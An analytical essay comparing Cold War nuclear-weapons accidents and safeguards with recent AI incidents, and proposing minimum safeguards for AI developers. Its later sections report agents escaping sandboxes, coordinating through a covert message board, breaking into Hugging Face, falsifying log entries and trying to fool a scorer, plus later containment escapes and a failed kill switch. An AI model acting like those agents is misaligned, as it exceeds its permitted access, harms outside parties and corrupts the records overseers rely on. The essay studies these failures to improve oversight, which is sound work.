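For much of the 1960s, the United States kept about a dozen B-52s loaded with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack on bomber bases could not destroy every bomber. This made deterrence more reliable but accidents more likely. Five of the 12 accidents between 1960 and 1968 were B-52 crashes.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, but the fourth, a switch set to "safe", blocked the firing signal. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs safety features for American nuclear weapons. Parker Jones, also of Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and wrote that this simple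 switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe".

The switch arguably did its job, but Jones pointed out that bombers had sometimes flown with such switches in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error.

In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants and took until April to recover a bomb from the sea.

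Two years later a B-52 crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. The crew had been monitoring the base's warning radar so that commanders could tell whether a sudden loss of contact with Thule meant an attack or a technical fault. As Sagan later argued, a nuclear explosion there could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a war.

The United States ended the armed flights the day after the Thule crash. By then it had more than 1,000 missiles in underground silos and over 650 on submarines, so it no longer relied on airborne bombers to survive a surprise attack. Because of this buildup, itself part of the arms race, the country gave up little security by ending the flights. Ending them did not require Soviet consent, and it removed the risk that a bomber on one of these flights would break up in mid-air.

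### Safer bombs

Competition had first made the bombs more dangerous. Crews kept the nuclear core of early weapons separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, partly so that crews could use the weapon faster. The designers then had to rely on switches to keep electricity away from the detonators.

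Conventional explosive surrounds a weapon's core and has to go off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. In a crash or fire, it is more likely to go off at one point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such an explosion has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above about four pounds of TNT. Early designs could miss this standard badly. According to Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion*, a 1957 test called Pascal-A yielded 55 tons. The two bombs that exploded at Palomares produced no nuclear yield, so this part of their design worked, but it did not prevent the contamination.

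Early official estimates of the overall risk were alarming. Weaver describes a Pentagon study that assumed Americans would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a maximum yearly chance of an accidental explosion of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. A second study estimated that if crews loaded the weapons onto planes, the chance of an explosion in any decade was 20% for hydrogen bombs and 100% for atomic bombs. No bomb has ever exploded this way, so the 100% figure was probably much too high.

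In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits that are still essentially in force. They apply to the chance that a weapon goes off before anyone has sent it the signal to arm:

- in normal storage and handling, at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime
- in an accident, at most one in a million each time

Earlier standards had often left it unclear whether "one in a million" applied to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a lifetime. If each of 30,000 weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of going off during its lifetime, the chance that at least one does is about 3%, far higher than one in a million. Under Walske's standard of one in a billion per weapon, that chance is about 0.003%.

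Nobody can check such small probabilities by counting accidents. Even if all 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list had been fair tests of modern weapons, the fact that none caused a nuclear explosion would rule out only probabilities above about 9% per accident. Sandia's engineers therefore studied how the parts behaved. They burned circuit boards and found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch and melting boards could create new electrical paths. They displayed the results in a "burned board room" for visiting officials.

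Their solution, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, works in three steps:

1. A metal barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb.
2. A switch in the barrier, called a strong link, opens the way only when it receives a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong signal locks it permanently.
3. A part that the bomb needs in order to explode, called a weak link, fails at a lower temperature than the barrier and the strong link. A fire therefore disables the bomb before it destroys the protection.

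Engineers can combine two safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents, so that both fail together only once in a million. But as with the checks on false alarms, this works only if the systems fail independently.

The military was slow to adopt these improvements. In the late 1950s the Army opposed an extra safety switch because it might stop a warhead from working when ordered. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem, since a weapon must always work on command and never otherwise. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C*, a history by the Sandia engineer Stevens (2001), dates the laboratory's formal questions about the safety of bombs on alert aircraft to 1974. Some older weapons stayed on alert until 1990, when only half the stockpile had the new features.

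The arms race does not fully explain this delay. Stevens recalls that, to his knowledge, Sandia never missed a weapon delivery date, which suggests that safety work did not hold up production. But refitting old weapons was expensive, and commanders took the absence of a disaster as evidence that the existing designs were good enough.

### Locks that need a code

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The first were electromechanical and used short codes. Later versions used longer codes and could disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. These locks mainly protect against deliberate misuse, so they would have made little difference at Goldsboro, where nobody was trying to set off the bomb.

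The original worry was about American weapons in Europe. Allied forces held many of them, with few American guards. Documents published by the National Security Archive describe fears of "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan for locks. He ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

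The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, objected that no single device could make the weapons both safer and quicker to use. They also considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for their purpose. The engineers had first called the device a "prescribed action link", but changed "prescribed" to "permissive", partly to make it sound less restrictive to the military.

Land-based Minuteman missiles in the United States got coded launch controls later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility study was ready. The Air Force eventually installed the controls, but Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the codes set to eight zeros until 1977. He said that his crew checklist included confirming that the panel showed only zeros. In 2014 the Air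 Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

The public evidence does not settle this dispute. Even if Blair was right, one person could not have launched a missile, because at least two officers had to turn their keys together. But his account is a plausible example of how a military could formally accept a safeguard and then remove most of its effect. An outside inspector who checked only that the locks were installed would have missed the problem.

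American officials also considered whether the Soviet Union should have such locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech, partly hoping that Moscow would take similar ones. Sharing a lock's design with a rival is harder than disclosing that the lock exists, because the rival may learn how to defeat it or suspect that an imported lock contains a hidden way to disable its weapons. A country with safer weapons might also keep more of them ready to fire, which is a form of risk compensation.

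Weaver reports that Sandia and a NATO workshop studied a wider exchange of safety methods among the five recognised nuclear powers in the mid-1990s. They worried that it could reveal other secrets or help a rival make its weapons more reliable, but concluded that it would be worthwhile. They recommended informal contacts and thought a formal summit would do more harm than good. This supports Danzig's argument for helping opponents control their technology, but the studies came after the Cold War, when there was much less to lose by helping Moscow.

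### The hotline and the duty to warn

During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed messages rather than voice calls, which gave leaders a precise text and time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. The two governments later moved the line to satellites and added fax machines, while both kept building missiles.

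The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents turned this kind of explanation into a duty. Each country promised to:

- maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use
- tell the other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war
- tell the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk
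- announce in advance any missile test that would go beyond its territory towards the other country

The agreement let each side choose its own safeguards and did not provide for inspections. It also left each side much room to judge when a warning was due. American officials apparently did not think the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979 required a notice, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter to complain about it. In October 1986, by contrast, Gorbachev quickly informed President Reagan when an explosion in the Atlantic crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

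Under a further agreement in May 1988, each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. The notice stated the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down. It went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in both capitals that handle such messages every day. Each country could then check launches detected by its satellites and radars against the notices. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

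It is hard to measure how much risk the hotline and the notices removed, because nobody can count the misunderstandings they prevented. Both measures depended on each government's internal communications. Norway had notified Russia about its research rocket in 1995, but the information may not have reached the right officers.

### Fewer collisions at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement provides better evidence, because people counted the incidents it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often bumped each other, and aircraft flew low over ships or pretended to attack them. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

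The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. McKinney's (2019) review of the book *Incidents at Sea* reports that Soviet officials apparently feared a rash young officer could start a superpower confrontation. John Warner, a civilian official who later became Secretary of the Navy, led the negotiations for the United States. Naval staff conducted the discussions in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

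The U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, sets rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft operate near each other. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the rules in detail. Ships must stay clear of each other, avoid disrupting formations and use standard signals. They may not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy must also announce dangerous exercises in advance.

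The rules set no minimum distance. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the Soviet Union wanted fixed distances but the United States refused, so the two sides postponed the question and have never resolved it. The rules also leave out encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement doesn't affect the size, weapons or structure of either side's forces.

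The two navies send complaints directly to each other through naval attachés, officers who work at embassies. They then review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that before the first meeting, in 1973, Vice Admiral Weinel told the American delegation to ignore Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right.

Pedrozo cites a fall from about 100 incidents a year before the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to 40 a year two years later, but these figures are second-hand. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's review of *Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler, the leading expert on the agreement, lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 that involved the United States and either the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navy. That averages about seven a year, so the two counts must use different definitions, and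 the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

There are several other possible explanations for the fall:

- **Vietnam:** American involvement in the war had brought the two navies close together, and American forces left in 1973.
- **Better relations:** The navies signed at a summit that also produced the first major limits on nuclear weapons, and both governments wanted to avoid trouble.
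- **A bad starting point:** Governments tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, and some improvement would have been likely anyway.
- **Technology:** Reconnaissance satellites had already replaced many dangerous spy flights. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) credits them with a steep fall in air incidents. But McKinney dates this change to about 1960, so it cannot explain a fall after 1972.

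The first two explanations may account for part of the early improvement, but they are less convincing for later years. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy, 1991) notes that the Soviet navy's distant operations seem to have peaked around 1984, so the ships did not simply stop meeting. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, says that changes in American strategy increased contact after several quiet years, but both sides mostly continued to behave professionally.

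The agreement also survived several tests. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight violations around its ship *Harlan County*. Navy leaders considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer persuaded them that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans attended but declined the lavish social events.

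The best evidence that the agreement changed behavior comes from particular complaints. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement, and the harassment stopped. That same year, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Soviets had ended certain practices after discussions at the annual meetings, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

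Nearly all of this testimony comes from Americans, who had reasons to present the agreement as a success. McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using almost no Russian sources. But Lehman's example includes a change by his own side, which makes it more credible than a list of Soviet concessions would be.

The agreement covered only the high seas. In February 1988, two American warships sailed into waters near Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a legal right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. The countries settled the dispute in 1989, when the Soviet Union accepted the right and the United States stopped demonstrating it there. The historian Zhang argues that the high-seas agreement only changed the form of the confrontation and did not ease tension. That is a fair objection to calling it a peace agreement, but reducing collisions is valuable even if the hostility continues.

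Compliance also worsened when relations did. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew very low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The two navies still met for a review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

### Unanswered calls in 2023

A line of communication works only if both sides are willing to use it. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. American officials said it was for spying, while China said it was for weather research and had drifted off course. Soon afterwards, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister on a secure line, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

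This failure was political, not technical. China had cancelled several military contacts in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. China withdrew contact when relations were bad, which was when the United States most wanted it. Some Chinese officials also compare safety arrangements to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver, because they think the arrangements encourage American forces to operate near China. The two governments agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

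Pedrozo had already doubted that the 1972 agreement would work with China. The American and Soviet navies both wanted freedom to sail the world's oceans, but China wanted to restrict foreign military activity near its coast. Much of the harassment of American ships also came from Chinese fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. He also argued that the Chinese navy was too weak for the United States to treat as an equal. That argument is out of date, but the two countries' interests still conflict.

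### Why some measures worked

The measures that lasted served both sides' interests, cost little relative strength and were mostly easy to check or in regular use:

| Measure | Cost in relative strength | How the other side could check | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of airborne alert | Small once missiles had replaced the bombers | Watching flights | None needed |
| Safer bomb designs | Small, but refits were expensive | Very hard | None needed |
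| Hotline | Almost none | Test messages | Hourly tests |
| 1971 accident agreement | Almost none | Hard for safeguards, easier for missile tests | Occasional |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Less freedom to harass | Crews saw violations themselves | Annual reviews |
| 1988 launch notifications | A little secrecy about tests | Satellites and radars | Before every launch |

The two sides could cooperate for different reasons. American officers saw the 1972 agreement as a technical arrangement. According to an American delegate whom Winkler quotes, the Soviet navy also valued it for the prestige of dealing directly with the United States Navy. That prestige gave Soviet admirals a reason to protect the agreement when relations were poor, and they were very conciliatory at the first review after the harassment of 1983.

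Meeting every year probably mattered because it gave officers a routine for handling complaints before a crisis began. If the navies had met only after serious incidents, each meeting would have looked like a concession. The annual schedule made it easier to attend in 1980, since the navies would have had to decide to skip the meeting.

Easy verification mattered less for measures that a country wanted for its own sake. The United States had good reasons to stop its bombs from accidentally exploding on American soil, whether or not the Soviet Union made its own bombs safer. But outsiders could put little pressure on the Pentagon to move faster, and the improvements took decades.

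Writing for the Pentagon, Lacy concluded that further naval measures tended to be either "manageable but marginal" or unacceptable. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because rivals may agree only to measures that hardly matter. The safer bombs are a counterexample, since an accidental nuclear explosion would have been a catastrophe even without a war. But both countries also kept thousands of missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made every false alarm more dangerous. None of the agreements changed that, because a side that accepted slower launches would have lost some of its relative strength.

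## AI accidents under competition so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. The break-in is the best-documented loss of control of AI systems so far, though it injured nobody and did far less damage than the Cold War's weapons accidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot".

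The accident happened at OpenAI, one of the leading competitors in the AI race, but that is not enough to show that competition caused it. A company without rivals could have made many of the same mistakes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them away from the internet and each other. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and had never intended to release.

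Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the company's technical report. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They turned a shared service for downloading software into a message board and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn from the result. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack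 was outside their instructions.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions in total and used accounts at four other services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

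OpenAI explains the attack more as a search for the test's answers, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face.

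### Missed signals

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Agents crash the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilds it after finding that they had taken control of it |
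| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and then the public |

A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. As at Chernobyl, the warning did not reach the people who needed it. The repair on 6 July closed the known route but left the underlying problem in place, much like the failed correction at NORAD in June 1980.

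OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This monitoring examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after learning what to look for. Fortune (2026) also cites research, including work at the rival company Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. These agents wrote about their plans quite openly, but future ones might not.

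### What remains disputed

The two investigations seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. The falsified entries were small and obvious tests, and the two statements may refer to different logs. The question matters because OpenAI relies on such records to catch misbehaviour.

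METR's investigation was also less independent than an official accident inquiry. METR and OpenAI agreed on its scope in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says it flagged any important removal. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the later attack on its infrastructure. They had so much material to read in six days that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

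Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. According to the Chinese news site Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and disclosed three escapes. An outside partner had set up the test networks incorrectly, so Anthropic's models could reach real servers. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

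These reports make it hard to blame one careless company. They do not show that competition is the cause, since all these companies train similar models in similar ways and there is no comparable developer without rivals. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looks, so a company that reports none may have checked less.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced work twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results.

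The second pause followed a smaller escape. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Qianlong, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was much faster than in July, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

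| | August | September to October |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | Up to 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Main changes | Stronger sandboxes, tighter network limits and wider monitoring | No live internet during training, and large-scale attempts by AI agents to break out |

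The August changes were incomplete when the two-week pause ended. Many tests and training jobs for Astra had not yet moved to safer systems, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. The changes also did not close the gap that an agent found in September.

The break-out tests before the October restart were more demanding. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents escaping from virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between isolated tasks. Before training resumed, OpenAI fixed the flaws that the tests found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the tests also helped protect other companies.

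But outsiders had not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its main safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified the fixes.

The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a week or two without dropping out of the race. OpenAI's models were still among the strongest available to the public in December. OpenAI's first pause did not depend on a matching pause by Anthropic, its closest rival. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic later froze part of its own training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability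 work, according to Qianlong.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop work for months, or would stop because of a danger that mainly threatens other people. OpenAI's agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, so the company had a selfish reason to fix the problem. The pauses also covered only part of its work, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

The monitoring is a more lasting cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If a company monitored a quarter of its computing, its total computing costs would rise by about 5%. A large company can afford that, though it is a small but real disadvantage against a rival that does no monitoring.

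### Evidence of haste

There is better evidence that competitive pressure affects how companies release their models, though these cases led to no known accident on the scale of July's. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had only days to test some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

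That explanation is plausible, because a set of questions that would take people weeks to run can take a computer hours. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months.

Companies have also released models without first publishing a safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Without such a document, outsiders cannot check the test results before people start using the model, even if the company did run the tests.

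But tests can also cause accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test meant to help OpenAI choose safeguards. The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a safety test. A rule that requires more tests for dangerous abilities could therefore increase the risk of an accident unless it also requires the tests to be run somewhere secure.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Many AI companies have promised in written policies to strengthen safeguards as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But such promises can depend on what competitors do.

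OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, is the clearest example of a safety policy that depends on what rivals do. It normally bars the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For the more serious "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But the company may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports.

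The policy attaches four conditions to such a change. OpenAI must:

- confirm that a rival really has changed the risk
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's

In May 2026, OpenAI said that the framework was still the foundation of its safety practice. In August it promised to revise the framework after the Hugging Face incident.

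The company reasons that if a dangerous system is already widely available, strict safeguards on a second one protect the public much less. This argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal can choose the less protected model. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because a second system that escapes adds a new danger however many others have already escaped.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level, but it allows OpenAI to come close. The least careful company can therefore influence its competitors' standards, much as unsafe moves seemed to spread between players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, although a board committee reviews their decisions.

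Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. His explanation is direct evidence that rivalry has weakened a company's safety commitments, but it does not show that the weaker commitment has caused an accident.

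### Would a slower race have helped?

For each case, a slower race and a specific safeguard might have had different effects:

| Case | Would a slower race have prevented it? | Would a specific safeguard have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Possibly, if OpenAI had investigated for longer before resuming tests | Very probably, through better monitoring or a response to the May warning |
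| September escape | Uncertain, since OpenAI had just spent weeks tightening its controls | Probably, through tougher break-out tests before work resumed |
| Anthropic's escapes | Uncertain | Probably, by checking that the test networks were isolated |
| Late safety documents | Probably | Yes, if companies had to publish them before release |

The restart on 7 July, a day after OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, is the strongest sign of haste in the Hugging Face case. But OpenAI has not said that a deadline or a rival influenced the decision to restart, and the published investigations do not establish that either did. In the Nedelin explosion, by contrast, a deadline clearly played a role.

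Competition may also have contributed less directly. OpenAI trained its research model to persist with difficult tasks and work with other agents. Both abilities are valuable in a commercial product, but they also made the attack more likely once the agents faced impossible tasks. A company without competitors would probably want the same abilities, but it could develop them more slowly and study their side effects first.

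The missing safeguards are much easier to identify than the effect of the race. OpenAI could have adopted some of them without losing much ground in the race, such as removing the apparently impossible tasks or making sure that the team handling the July outage knew what another team had seen in May.

### When competition favours safety

Customers give companies a reason to make their products reliable, and OpenAI developed useful safeguards for its products before it applied similar protection to its research. It found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. An automatic reviewer that the company offers to customers would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

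Customers can leave a company whose product deletes their files, but they have little influence over how it tests a model it never sells, because they cannot see that testing. The July accident began in the part of OpenAI where market pressure was weakest.

A developer can also be liable for harm to victims who are not its customers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger financial reason to secure their internal tests, whatever their rivals do.

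But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage openness. METR's investigators acknowledged that their findings might make companies less willing to invite outside investigators after an accident. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each notice could become evidence against the company. Fear of the consequences also led Britain to hide the Windscale report. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in about a week after the attack ended, but Hugging Face was already investigating and had reported the attack to the police (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The break-in would have been much harder to keep secret than an accident inside a closed laboratory.

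## Minimum safeguards for each AI developer and military

A government can impose minimum safety duties on its own AI developers and armed forces without a rival's agreement, although these duties are harder to justify domestically if the rival does not impose similar ones.

Six safeguards would address most of the failures in past accidents. The delays in the table are rough estimates and assume that the developer prepares during training.

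| Safeguard | Trigger | Duty | Evidence | Enforcer | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Before staff use, release and any major upgrade | Measure dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour | Full results, including failed runs | Regulator with power to block use | One to four weeks |
| Containment and halt | Before a model first uses tools | Isolate and monitor the model, and be able to stop every copy | Break-out tests and timed drills | Regulator, through surprise drills | Days, plus extra computing |
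| Outside audit | Every year and before a major release | Check that the other safeguards work | Auditor's own tests and access to logs | Regulator that approves auditors | None if it runs alongside other work |
| Incident reporting | A model reaches a system it should not, even if nobody is hurt | Warn the government within 24 hours | Preserved logs | Regulator that can fine | Hours of staff time |
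| Staff protection | A worker reasonably believes there is danger | Provide a channel outside management and ban retaliation | Records of warnings and replies | Courts | None |
| Human authority over force | A system selects or recommends targets | Give a named person time and information to refuse | Decision logs and realistic trials | Defence ministry and legislature | Months of trials, then seconds or minutes per decision |

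It is especially important to require tests before staff use a model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed it. A model may also gain access to a company's code and computers when staff start using it. Upgrades should require tests too, because a model that was safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can run software.

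Containment has to come before the tests, since a developer needs somewhere secure to measure a model's ability to break into computers.

Halting a model takes three steps: somebody notices a problem, somebody decides to stop the model, and the equipment stops it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible for the attack, so a faster shutdown system would have made little difference. A useful drill therefore starts with a hidden fault and times all three steps.

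### The White House Accord

The closest American equivalent to a minimum governance standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up for its most capable models:

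1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
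4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

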